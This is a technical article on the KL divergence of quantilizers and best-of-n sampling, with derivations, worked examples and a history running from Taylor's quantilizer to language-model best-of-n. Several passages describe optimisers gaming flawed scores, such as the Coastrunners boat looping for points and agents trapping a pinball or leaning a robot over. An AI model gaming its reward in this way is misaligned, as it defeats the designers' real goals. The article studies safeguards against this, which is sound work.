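# KL divergence of quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

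## Background: measuring how far selection moves a distribution

Quantilizers and best-of-n samplers are two rules for choosing among outputs that a system produces at random. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the possible outputs. Best-of-n draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Neither rule is guaranteed to select the highest-scoring possible output, which matters because scores are imperfect. Researchers commonly express how strongly either rule selects for high scores as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the rule changes the outputs' probabilities.

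A language model asked to summarise a news article assigns a probability to every text it could write, and each run draws one text from that distribution. This is the base distribution, the one before any selection, and papers on language models mostly call it the reference policy. The score is the number used to rank outputs. For language models it usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries and trained such a network to predict the log odds that people would prefer a given summary.

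The designers want a good summary. A summary's quality is its true value, which the score only estimates, and the two can differ widely. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) cites a system that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners and maximised its points by travelling in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race.

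A selection rule uses the base distribution and the score to produce a new distribution over the same outputs. At one extreme, it ignores the score and leaves the distribution unchanged. At the other, it always returns the highest-scoring output. Quantilizers and best-of-n samplers fall between these extremes, and KL divergence is the usual measure of how far they move the distribution from the base.

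### The KL divergence

Write B for the base distribution and P for the distribution after selection. The KL divergence is

KL(P‖B) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / B(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x (for continuous distributions an integral replaces the sum). The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability ratio of the outcome: its probability under the selection rule divided by its probability under the base. A ratio of 3 means that selection has made the outcome three times as likely; a ratio of 0 means that selection has ruled it out. KL is the average of the log ratio, with each outcome weighted by how often it comes up after selection. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree.

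For example, suppose the base distribution is a fair coin and the rule always returns heads. The probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 1, a ratio of 2. Tails has a ratio of 0, but it adds nothing to the average because it never occurs under the new distribution. The KL divergence is therefore log 2, or about 0.693.

Swapping the two distributions makes the KL infinite. The average is now over the fair coin, which lands tails half the time, but "always heads" gives tails zero probability, so the ratio for tails is 0.5 divided by 0.

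*Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence* explains the asymmetry of KL divergence using surprise, defined as minus the log of an outcome's probability. KL(P‖B) is the average extra surprise of an observer who expects B when the truth is P. Someone who expects a fair coin and sees only heads is mildly surprised at every toss, while someone who is certain of heads and sees tails is infinitely surprised. When both distributions give every outcome some probability, the KL is finite in both directions but can still differ. For example, if P is a coin that lands heads three times in four and B is a fair coin, KL(P‖B) is 0.131 nats and KL(B‖P) is 0.144 nats.

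Work on quantilizers and best-of-n puts the selected distribution first in the KL divergence. In that order the KL stays finite, because both rules return only outputs the base distribution could have produced, and there is a limit to how much they can raise any output's probability.

Natural logarithms give KL in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. One bit is about 0.693 nats, and the KL of "always heads" from the fair coin is exactly one bit. Each additional nat multiplies the typical probability ratio (strictly, the geometric mean) by e, about 2.72. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) steered some of their training runs towards a KL of 8 nats, at which the model's outputs are typically about 3,000 times as likely as they were under the base model. The KL of a text is a sum over its tokens, the words and word fragments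 that make it up. Their continuations were 24 tokens long, so the shift averaged only a third of a nat per token.

### Why designers want it small

Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model to continue passages from books in a positive tone. The model's reward was the score minus β times the log probability ratio, which on average subtracts β times the KL, so β is the penalty per nat. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this penalised objective as the typical one for training on human preferences, explaining that a model which maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

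One argument for the penalty is that it preserves ordinary behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues asked their raters to judge only style and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they let the model move further from the base, it reached higher rewards but wrote less natural text. Similarly, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a small KL is desirable because it implies that the model largely keeps the base model's capabilities.

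Some direct evidence supports this, but it comes from retraining models rather than from selecting among their outputs. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, trained it further on the digits alone, and measured how much worse it got at the clothing task. A function of the KL alone accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. In language models the figure was 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, and in some cases a larger KL did not come with more forgetting.

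The results of these two works make it plausible that distance from the base tracks lost ability, but they do not establish this for a quantilizer or a best-of-n sampler at a given number of nats. Both works compute KL with the base distribution first, the order in which the KL for "always heads" is infinite. Also, selection at the moment of answering does not change the model's weights, so it cannot cause forgetting.

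The other part of the case is that the score can be wrong. A reward model learns from samples that people have rated, and its predictions are least trustworthy for outputs unlike those samples. Stiennon and colleagues give this as one of two reasons for their KL term; the other is to stop the language model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) starts from the observation that optimising an imperfect reward model too far can lower the output quality it is meant to predict.

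Limiting KL is a reasonable precaution against errors in the score, but it is no guarantee by itself, because the protection it gives depends on how the errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some distributions reach arbitrarily high scores with no more true value than the base. When the errors are light-tailed, the paper finds that loosening the KL penalty can bring arbitrarily high true value.

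KL is also used as a common scale for comparing methods. Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes KL as measuring "how much optimization we have done". According to Beirami and colleagues, researchers now customarily compare alignment methods by plotting the expected score, or the rate at which people or a reward model prefer the outputs, against KL. Readers of such a plot can easily treat two methods with the same KL as having applied the same amount of optimization.

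### Ranks in place of outputs

Summaries are awkward to work with mathematically, but we can describe both rules using only each output's rank u, the probability that a fresh sample from the base would score lower. An output with u = 0.9 scores higher than nine in ten base samples.

If no single score value has positive probability, the ranks of base samples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of them are above 0.9 and half are above 0.5. This is true whatever the outputs are and however the scores are otherwise distributed. The probability density of the ranks is therefore a flat line of height 1.

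Any rule that depends only on rank then becomes another curve over the same interval, a density g(u) with total area 1. The height of the curve is the ratio of an output's probability under the rule to its original probability, so outputs become more likely where g(u) is above 1 and less likely where it is below. The KL is therefore the integral of g(u) · log g(u) from 0 to 1.

A rule that picks from the upper half of the ranks three times in four has a curve with height 0.5 on the lower half and 1.5 on the upper half. Its KL is 0.131 nats, the same as for the coin that lands heads three times in four. The KL is the same whether the outputs are summaries or chess moves, and whatever the range of the scores.

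Exponential tilting multiplies each output's base probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. It produces the distribution that maximises the penalised objective of Ziegler and colleagues. The result depends on the size of each score as well as its rank, so the curve changes with the distribution of scores.

The ranks are evenly spread only if the distribution is atomless, meaning that it has no atoms, which are single outcomes with positive probability. Real language models break this condition, because a model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, so every one of its outputs is an atom. This matters a great deal for a yes-or-no question but hardly at all for a long summary, where any particular wording is extremely unlikely.

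Ranks still work with an adjustment that Beirami and colleagues use. They order the outputs from lowest score to highest and assign each a segment of the interval from 0 to 1, with length equal to its base probability. Drawing a point u uniformly from the interval and returning the output whose segment contains it gives a sample from the base distribution. For a fair coin with heads scoring higher, tails gets the segment from 0 to 0.5 and heads gets the rest.

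Flattening the curve over a stretch removes the detail inside it. A rule that puts all its weight on the top quarter of the ranks has a curve of height 4 there and a KL of log 4, or 1.386 nats. When applied to the coin, the rule always returns heads, which only doubles the probability of heads, so the KL is log 2, or 0.693 nats. Atoms can never raise the KL, because flattening a curve over a stretch either lowers its KL or leaves it unchanged. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, makes the same kind of substitution with an exponential variable instead of a uniform one. The KL of the ranks is exact if the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function, but it is only an upper bound where that function jumps, so the usual best-of-n formula can overstate the true KL.

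Two outputs tie when they have the same score. A coarse score produces ties even when the base distribution is atomless. For example, if the score is whether a program passes its tests, all passing programs tie. A rule that keeps the top fraction of outputs then needs a way to divide a tied group that straddles the cutoff. Carey follows the original definition of the quantilizer and orders the tied outputs arbitrarily. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the available probability among the tied outputs in proportion to their base probabilities.

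The choice of how to break ties can change the KL without changing the score. Suppose four outputs have base probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The first scores lowest, the middle two tie, and the last scores highest. If we keep the top 40%, the best output gets half of the new probability and the tied pair gets the other half, however the tie is broken.

| How the tied pair divides its half | Probability of the 0.2 output | Probability of the 0.1 output | KL in nats |
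|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to base probability | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.714 |
| The 0.1 output ranks first | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.743 |
| The 0.2 output ranks first | 0.5 | 0 | 0.916 |

The average score is the same in all three rows. Even in this small case, the KL divergence does not determine how a rule changes the probability of each output.

### Two dials

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, proposed the quantilizer as a rule for agents that choose actions. In MIRI's plain-language announcement, *New paper* (2015), the base might be a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them, and the rule picks at random among the best few per cent. The quantilizer has one parameter, q. At q = 1 it samples from the unchanged base, and as q shrinks towards 0 it approaches the highest-scoring action that the base allows.

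The parameter n controls how strongly best-of-n selects. At n = 1, it returns an ordinary base sample. Raising n raises the expected score and moves the output distribution further from the base distribution.

For an atomless base, the KL is log(1/q) for the quantilizer and log n − (n−1)/n for best-of-n, so q and n can be chosen to give matching values. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 and a best-of-26 sampler both have a KL of 2.30 nats, but their densities on the rank interval are quite different. The quantilizer's density is constant over the top tenth and zero elsewhere, while the best-of-26 density rises smoothly towards the top and is positive everywhere above the bottom rank. With the order of the distributions reversed, the quantilizer's KL is infinite because it excludes nine tenths of what the base would produce, whereas Mroueh's bound for best-of-n in that direction, n − 1 − log n, gives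 21.7 nats at n = 26.

The open question is whether such differences matter when choosing between a quantilizer and a best-of-n sampler. At the same KL, the two may differ in the scores they reach and in how much harm they can do when the score is wrong.

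## 2015–2019: Quantilizers and the log(1/q) result

Jessica Taylor described the quantilizer in 2015 and presented it the next year at AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop. She wanted a precise form of satisficing, which means settling for any action that is good enough. A plain satisficer might build a machine that maximises the score, because that is an effective way to get a good enough score. MIRI argued that a quantilizer can avoid this. If building such a machine is very rare under the base distribution, it stays rare under the quantilizer, however well it scores.

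To construct a quantilizer by hand, list the actions from the highest expected score to the lowest and accept them in turn until their base probabilities add up to q. Each accepted action a gets probability B(a)/q, and every other action gets zero. (In practice, one can draw from the base until a sample's score reaches a fixed threshold, which is threshold sampling.)

Suppose three actions, from best to worst, have base probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. A 0.2-quantilizer returns the best action a quarter of the time and the second best three quarters of the time. The second is still three times as likely as the first, as in the base distribution, because the quantilizer uses the score only to decide which actions to keep.

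At q = 0.1 the cutoff falls partway through the second action. The best action gets probability 0.5 and the second gets the remaining 0.5, although B(a)/q would give it 1.5. Taylor's 2015 definition covers this case and ties with a single rule. Write w for the total base probability of the actions that score above the cutoff, and t for the total of those that score exactly at it. The higher-scoring actions use up w of the allowance q, and the actions at the cutoff share the remaining q − w in proportion to their base probabilities:

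P(a) = (1/q) · (q − w) · B(a)/t.

Under the 2016 paper's arbitrary ordering of ties, which Carey follows, at most one action straddles the cutoff.

### Why the KL is log(1/q)

On the rank interval, the quantilizer's density is 1/q over the top stretch of length q and zero elsewhere. The KL divergence is the integral of the density times its log, which is q · (1/q) · log(1/q) = log(1/q). Every output the quantilizer can return has this same log ratio, so averaging over outputs doesn't change it.

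| q | Probability ratio of accepted outputs | KL in nats | KL in bits | KL in nats when the base is a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.693 | 1.00 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.303 | 3.32 | 0.693 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.605 | 6.64 | 0.693 |

The middle three columns hold for an atomless base without ties. Each halving of q adds one bit.

The formula is exact when the accepted outputs have a total base probability of exactly q. An atomless base without ties always allows this. A base with atoms allows it only when q falls on a boundary between them. Otherwise the outputs at the cutoff have a ratio below 1/q, and under Taylor's 2015 rule the KL is

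log(1/q) − ((q − w)/q) · log( t/(q − w) ).

The subtracted term is positive because the group at the cutoff has more base probability than the part of q that remains after the higher-scoring outcomes are included. For a fair coin with heads scoring higher, q = 0.1 gives w = 0 and t = 0.5. The KL is then log 10 − log 5 = log 2, which is 0.693 nats rather than the 2.303 nats given by log(1/q). Lowering q to 0.01 leaves the KL at log 2 because the quantilizer already returns heads every time.

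If ties are broken arbitrarily, the same expression holds with t as the base probability of the one output that straddles the cutoff and w as the total base probability of the outputs ranked above it. The four-output example in the background section had a cutoff of 40%, and log(1/0.4) is 0.916 nats. Of the three ways to break its tie, only the one that put the boundary exactly at 40% reached that figure.

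With a coarse score, the gap between the two tie rules can be large even if each output is extremely unlikely. Suppose 30% of the programs a model writes pass all their tests, and the score is simply pass or fail. A 0.1-quantilizer that divides probability among tied programs in proportion to their original probabilities can return any passing program, and its KL is log(1/0.3), or 1.204 nats. One that orders the passing programs arbitrarily keeps only a third of them, and its KL is 2.303 nats. Both return a passing program every time, so the extra 1.1 nats do not improve the score.

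### The cap on expected cost

Taylor justifies the quantilizer with a theorem that bounds harm the score leaves out. Let the cost c(a) of action a be any nonnegative function. Then the expected cost under a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution.

The proof takes two steps. No action's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, so P(a) ≤ B(a)/q for every action, including those at the cutoff. Multiplying both sides by c(a), which is not negative, and summing over the actions gives

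Σ P(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(a) · c(a).

This bound holds even if the designer does not know what the cost is. Suppose a person trading shares would crash the market one time in a million. A 0.01-quantilizer based on that person's behaviour would crash it at most one time in 10,000, even if crashing the market were the highest-scoring action. The bound is tight because the expected cost rises by a factor of exactly 100 when all the cost lies in the top 1% of actions.

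Taylor also proved that, among rules that keep the expected cost within 1/q times the base level for every possible cost function, none has a higher expected score than the quantilizer. For any action a*, one possible cost function assigns 1/B(a*) to a* and zero to every other action. The expected cost is then 1 under the base and P(a*)/B(a*) under the rule, so P(a*) can be at most B(a*)/q. The quantilizer gets the highest expected score within this limit by giving the maximum probability to the best actions first, until the total reaches 1.

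The theorem depends on the largest probability ratio, whereas KL is an average of log ratios. For a quantilizer on an atomless base without ties, each determines the other, so a KL of 2.303 nats corresponds to a maximum ratio of ten. This is because the quantilizer increases the probability density by the same factor for every outcome it can select. Other rules can exceed a ratio of ten at the same KL.

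### What the cap assumes about the base

The guarantee bounds expected harm only relative to the base distribution. A tenfold cap may be acceptable where ordinary human actions carry little expected harm, but if the base distribution produces disasters one time in twenty, the same cap permits them half the time.

Carey restated the theorem in a form that makes its conditions easier to see. He split an action's true value into the score and a hidden part, and assumed that the hidden part averages at least −k under the base distribution. The rationale is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions will show it in demonstrations. If the hidden part is never positive, the expected true value under the quantilizer is at least the expected score minus k/q.

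The guarantee is much weaker if the hidden part can be positive. Carey's more general bound allows the hidden part to reach +c for some actions, which lowers the guarantee by a further c · (1/q − 1). With k = 0.01, c = 1 and q = 0.1, the guaranteed shortfall grows from 0.1 to 9.1. This happens because large hidden benefits can offset large hidden losses in the base average, and a quantilizer might keep the losses while discarding the benefits.

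Taylor recognised this problem. MIRI reported that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose half of the base actions do 1,000 units of unseen good and half do 1,000 units of unseen harm, so the base does no net harm on average. If the harmful actions happen to score higher, a 0.1-quantilizer does 1,000 units of harm every time. The theorem still holds because it covers only the harm, which already averages 500 under the base. This case is realistic wherever small actions have large and unpredictable consequences.

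Carey also worked out which strategies have the best guarantee under other limits on the hidden part. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good but never worse than some fixed amount, the best guarantee comes from either maximisation or imitation of the base, rather than from a quantilizer in between. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

He also extends the argument to methods that add an imitation term to the objective and then choose the single best action. When the actions form a continuum, each has zero base probability, so any rule that settles on one can incur unlimited loss. The rule has to spread probability over many actions, because a penalty for unusual actions does not prevent this loss by itself.

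### Quantilizing more than once

The cap weakens quickly when a system acts repeatedly, as most do. Taylor illustrated this with two independent games. In each, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and gains that amount, and the base distribution is uniform over those numbers.

An agent that quantilizes each game separately at q = 0.125 picks both numbers uniformly from 0.875 to 1. The possible pairs fill a square with an area of 1/64, so each is 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. An agent that quantilizes the pair jointly at the same q picks uniformly from all pairs whose sum is at least 1.5. These pairs fill a triangle with an area of 1/8, so each is only 8 times as likely. If every harmful outcome lies in the small square, quantilizing separately multiplies the expected harm by 64, while quantilizing jointly multiplies it by 8.

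Two separate picks at q = 1/8 have a KL of log 64, or 4.159 nats, while one joint pick at the same q has a KL of log 8, or 2.079 nats. The probability of two independent choices is the product of their probabilities, so the probability ratios multiply and their logs add. A second separate pick at the same q therefore doubles the KL but squares the cap on cost. After T picks, the KL is T · log(1/q) and the cap is (1/q)^T.

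The separate picks average 1.875 points, against 1.667 for the joint pick at q = 1/8. But quantilizing the pair jointly at q = 1/64 has the same KL and the same 64-fold cap as the separate picks, and it averages slightly more, 1.882 points, as the optimality theorem implies. Separate picks can also respect a joint cap of 8 if each uses q = 0.354, but they then average 1.646 points, slightly less than the joint pick with that cap.

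Text generation has the same structure because a model writes one token at a time. Quantilizing each of 24 tokens at q = 0.5 can produce a total KL of 16.6 nats and make some texts almost 17 million times as likely. Quantilizing the whole text once at q = 0.5 can at most double the probability of any text.

The multiplication is harmless if costs add up over the choices. Suppose the cost of a pair of actions is the cost of the first plus the cost of the second. Each part rises by at most a factor of 1/q, so the total does too, and repeated quantilization is as safe as a single pick. Additivity is a substantive assumption about the world, though, and Taylor gave an example in which it fails badly.

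Taylor's example is a trading system that buys or sells one share of Google every minute, with a base distribution that does each half the time. Another computer records the trades as zeros and ones and, after a million of them, runs the record as a program, so the system could launch a dangerous program by trading in the exact pattern of its code. Each trade in that pattern is only twice as likely as under the base, so assuming additive costs would imply that the system is at most twice as costly as the base. But the whole sequence is 2^1,000,000 times as likely. Taylor did not think that independent quantilizers would really behave like this, but used the example to argue against relying on additive costs to justify them.

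A compromise is possible for agents that move through a series of states, such as a robot in a building. It assumes that harm adds up according to the states the agent visits, and caps how much more of its time the agent spends in each state than it would under the base. Efficient algorithms can find the best policy under this kind of cap. The approach still leaves out harm that depends on a pattern across many steps, as in the trading example.

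### Is a quantilizer just an optimiser with few bits?

One critic has argued that quantilizers add nothing to the older and less promising idea of letting a powerful optimiser communicate only a few bits. The critic claims that a q-quantilizer performs about as well, on any goal, as a perfect optimiser whose strategy must fit into log2(1/q) bits. The quantilizer's KL divergence is also log2(1/q) bits, so the objection gives the formula a concrete meaning.

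The argument also works in the other direction. Suppose q = 2^(−n) and a pseudorandom generator produces a long, fixed list of strategies that resembles a sample from the base distribution. One strategy in 2^n is in the top fraction q, so the first such strategy almost certainly appears within a small multiple of 2^n entries. Writing down its position takes about n bits. An optimiser with slightly more than n bits can therefore do at least as well as a typical pick of the quantilizer.

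For the converse, suppose the base gives more probability to strategies with short descriptions, so that every n-bit strategy has probability at least 2^(−(n+m)) for some constant m. A quantilizer with q = 2^(−(n+m)) accepts only strategies that score at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. Each system therefore matches the other's score if it is allowed a few extra bits. The critic concluded that MIRI's researchers, who had already judged restrictions on an AI's output inadequate, should judge quantilizers inadequate too.

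This comparison is sound as an account of the scores the two systems reach, but it leaves out the harm they can do on the way. Suppose the base is uniform over a million actions, and an optimiser may name one entry on a fixed list of 100, which takes 6.64 bits. If the highest-scoring entry is a disaster, the optimiser returns it every time, and its probability has risen a million-fold. A 0.01-quantilizer has the same number of bits, but it returns any given action at most one time in 10,000. (If the optimiser drew a new list of 100 each time, it would be a best-of-100 sampler, and a cap on the ratio would return.)

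The objection does hold against some base distributions. If the base is a random string of instructions, a dangerous strategy that takes n bits to specify has a base probability of about 2^(−n). The designer also needs an extremely small q to get anything useful, since nearly all random motor commands just make a robot twitch. If q is as small as 2^(−n), the theorem still holds, but it only caps the dangerous strategy's probability at 2^n times its base probability. That cap is about 1, so the quantilizer could return the dangerous strategy every time.

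A base distribution that imitates people needs far less selection. Suppose people steering a robot by joystick manage to make coffee half the time. If success determines the score, a 0.25-quantilizer of their behaviour always succeeds with only two bits of selection. Any accident the operators would cause becomes at most four times as likely. The number of bits measures how much selection the quantilizer adds, while the safety of the result depends on the base distribution.

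### Choosing q

Lowering q raises both the expected score and the upper bound on cost. If the hidden part of the true value is never positive, Carey's bound allows this tradeoff to be settled by choosing the q that maximises the expected score minus k/q.

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base, the quantilizer's expected score is 1 − q/2. With k = 0.01, imitating the base guarantees a true value of 0.49. As q decreases, the guarantee peaks at 0.859 when q = 0.141 (a KL of 1.96 nats), then falls to −0.005 when q = 0.01 (4.6 nats), which is worse than imitation. If even the best q gives a negative guarantee and doing nothing is worth zero, the agent should do nothing. Choosing q is difficult in practice because the best q depends on k, the average of a loss that nobody has specified.

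In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt and colleagues derived a similar rule from an assumption about how many rewards are wrong. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a small fraction ε of the states are corrupt, meaning that the observed reward there may be false. The agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is at or above a threshold, goes there and stays.

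The guarantee requires that high rewards are not too rare, meaning that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have an observed reward of δ or more. A threshold of δ = 1 − √ε then maximises the agent's guaranteed average reward, where ε is the fraction of states that are corrupt. With 100 states and one corrupt state, the threshold is 0.9 and at least ten states qualify. At most one of those ten is corrupt, so the agent's expected true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A maximiser could settle in the corrupt state and receive a true reward of zero.

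If exactly ten states qualify, this agent is a 0.1-quantilizer over a uniform base, with a KL of 2.303 nats. If more qualify, the KL is smaller. A fixed threshold limits KL only if one knows how much of the base lies above it, which here follows from the assumption about high rewards.

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks in which the agent saw a flawed score. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot has to stay up and move forward, but the score was how far it leaned. The third task was a pinball video game in which trapping the ball between two bumpers earns endless points. The agent saw the ordinary game score, and the true value was that score minus a penalty for the time the ball was trapped.

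The base distribution came from recordings of people playing: 901 runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by score and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q. The reported results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01 with five random seeds, although the method description gives a narrower range of 0.125 to 0.5. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the recordings and with reinforcement learning agents that maximised the score.

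The maximisers exploited the flaw in every task. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers achieved a higher true value than the maximisers on all three tasks.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was substantially better than the imitator, but quantilizers with larger values of q were not. In Mountain Car and pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks is therefore too generous. Quantilization also worked best in Hopper, although Carey's theorem gives a useful guarantee only in pinball, the one task of the three where the hidden part is never positive.

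Lowering q raised the score in Mountain Car and Hopper, as expected, but pinball scores showed no clear trend. This may be partly because the network had too little data to learn from. The top 1% of the recordings is only about 38 runs of Hopper, nine of Mountain Car and four of pinball.

Carey notes that the guarantees apply to the exact quantilizer, and that his networks only approximate one from a finite set of recordings. The log(1/q) result is limited in the same way. Choosing the top 1% of the recordings gives a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, but a network that imitates 38 runs imperfectly may do things that none of the players would have done. Its KL from the players' behaviour could be much larger than log(1/q), and the 100-fold cap on cost would no longer hold.

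## 2020–2022: A formula for best-of-n

To build an exact quantilizer, a designer must know the cutoff score for the top fraction q of the base distribution, while best-of-n only requires choosing n. From 2020, researchers who used best-of-n on language models had a formula for its KL divergence from the base distribution, log n − (n−1)/n.

### The derivation

Assume that the base is atomless and that no two outputs tie. Each of the n outputs then has a rank u, and the ranks are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The output with the highest score also has the highest rank. That rank is below a given value u only if all n ranks are, which happens with probability u^n. The derivative of this probability is the density of the winner's rank:

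g(u) = n · u^(n−1).

For n = 2, the density rises linearly from 0 at the bottom rank to 2 at the top. For larger n, it stays close to 0 over most of the interval, then rises steeply to n at the top.

The KL is the integral of g(u) · log g(u). The logarithm splits into log n, which is constant, and (n−1) · log u, so

KL = log n + (n−1) · (mean of log u),

where the mean is over the winner's rank. Integration by parts gives that mean:

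∫ n · u^(n−1) · log u du = [u^n · log u] − ∫ u^(n−1) du = 0 − 1/n.

The bracket vanishes at both ends, because log 1 is zero and u^n shrinks faster than log u grows as u approaches zero. Putting −1/n into the previous line gives

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

Near the top of the interval, log u is almost the same as u − 1, so a mean log u of −1/n places the winner about 1/n below the top on average. For the best of 64 draws, that distance is about 1/64.

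| n | log n | KL in nats | Share of the base that a quantilizer with this KL keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 82.4% |
| 4 | 1.386 | 0.636 | 52.9% |
| 10 | 2.303 | 1.403 | 24.6% |
| 64 | 4.159 | 3.175 | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 6.908 | 5.909 | 0.27% |

Doubling n adds log 2 − 1/(2n) nats to the KL divergence. Going from one draw to two adds 0.193 nats, and going from two to four adds 0.443. For large n, each doubling adds almost 0.693 nats, or one bit, which is the amount added by halving q in a quantilizer.

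### Why neither the base nor the score appears

The formula does not depend on the base distribution because, without atoms or ties, the ranks of its outputs are always spread evenly. Nor does it depend on the score, since best-of-n uses scores only to order the outputs, and doubling or cubing every score leaves the same winner. Stiennon and colleagues listed this as an advantage of best-of-n when they used it to compare ways of scoring summaries.

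Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, write an output's probability ratio as n · F^(n−1), where F is the probability that a base sample scores no higher than the output. Without ties, F is the output's rank.

The formula makes the KL very easy to compute, because it requires neither the model's probabilities nor any samples. Estimating the KL by sampling would require the probability of each winner under best-of-n, which depends on how the winner ranks among everything the model could have written.

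The formula also doesn't depend on how well the score measures quality. If someone assigns a fixed random number to every possible summary and ranks summaries by that number, best-of-64 has a KL of 3.175 nats, the same as with a reward model that measures quality well.

### The missing nat

People often describe best-of-n as taking the top 1/n of the base distribution. Based on this description, the April 2022 OpenAI post *Measuring Goodhart's law*, by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, gives log n as the naive guess for the KL divergence and calls it roughly correct.

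The guess amounts to replacing best-of-n with a quantilizer at q = 1/n, whose KL is log n. A 0.1-quantilizer makes every output in the top tenth ten times as likely, while best-of-10 reaches that ratio only at the very top. Its ratio is 6.3 at rank 0.95 and 3.9 at rank 0.9. In 35% of runs, none of the ten draws lands in the top tenth, so the winner comes from lower down. The KL of best-of-10, which is the average log ratio, is therefore 1.403, compared with 2.303 for the quantilizer.

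As n grows, the chance that the winner misses the top 1/n approaches 1/e, about 37%, and the gap between log n and the true KL approaches one nat. Since a nat corresponds to a factor of e, best-of-n with large n has the same KL as a quantilizer that keeps roughly the top 2.7/n.

An error of one nat is small at n = 1,000, where the KL is nearly six nats, but it matters more when choosing n to reach a given KL. Hilton and Gao say that reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 samples, whereas the naive guess gives about 22,000. At small n, the error is less than a nat but larger relative to the KL. For best-of-2, the guess is 3.6 times the true value.

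### An older result in statistics

Statisticians had the underlying result well before anyone applied it to language models. The order statistics of a sample are its values in sorted order, and the highest of n scores is the last of these. In *Information properties of order statistics and spacings*, Ebrahimi, Soofi and Zahedi (2004) showed that the KL between an order statistic and the distribution that produced the data is distribution-free, meaning that it is the same for every continuous distribution and can be computed using uniform samples. They mainly used the probability integral transformation, which replaces each value with its rank within the distribution.

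Best-of-n is the special case that selects the largest value. The theorem also covers the other positions, so returning the second-highest of ten draws would give a KL of 0.882 nats under any continuous distribution of scores.

Dytso, Cardone and Rush explain why results of this kind hold in *Measuring Dependencies of Order Statistics*. If the distribution function is invertible, values can be converted to ranks and back without loss, and KL does not change under a reversible relabelling. They apply this argument to the related question of how strongly the order statistics of one sample depend on each other, and credit Wong and Chen with a distribution-free result about entropy from 1990. They also calculate the one integral used in the best-of-n formula, which gives the average log of the m-th smallest of n uniform draws as ψ(m) − ψ(n+1), where ψ is the digamma function. For the largest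 draw, this is −1/n.

Mroueh gets the same answer starting from exponential variables, a standard model for the lifetime of a light bulb. The KL divergence of the lifetime of the last of n such bulbs to fail from the lifetime of a single bulb is log n − (n−1)/n.

Because the statistical theorem is about numbers, applying it directly to best-of-n gives the KL between the distributions of the winner's score and an ordinary sample's score. The KL between the distributions of the texts themselves is the same, because the ratio of a text's probability under best-of-n to its probability under ordinary sampling depends only on its score.

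### From a footnote to a standard formula

Stiennon and colleagues give the formula twice in the appendices to their 2020 summarisation paper, in a footnote to their study of best-of-n and in the caption of a table of best-of-n models. Both times they say that they calculate the KL analytically, but they give no derivation and state no conditions for the formula. The table lists 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512, all of which match the formula. Their largest experiment used n = 2,048, for which the formula gives 6.6 nats.

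They needed the KL to compare best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one scale. They also sent best-of-n summaries to human raters and trained later reward models partly on the resulting comparisons.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) made heavier use of best-of-n. They trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser, then had it write 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one a reward model ranked highest. With their largest model, people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer 68% of the time.

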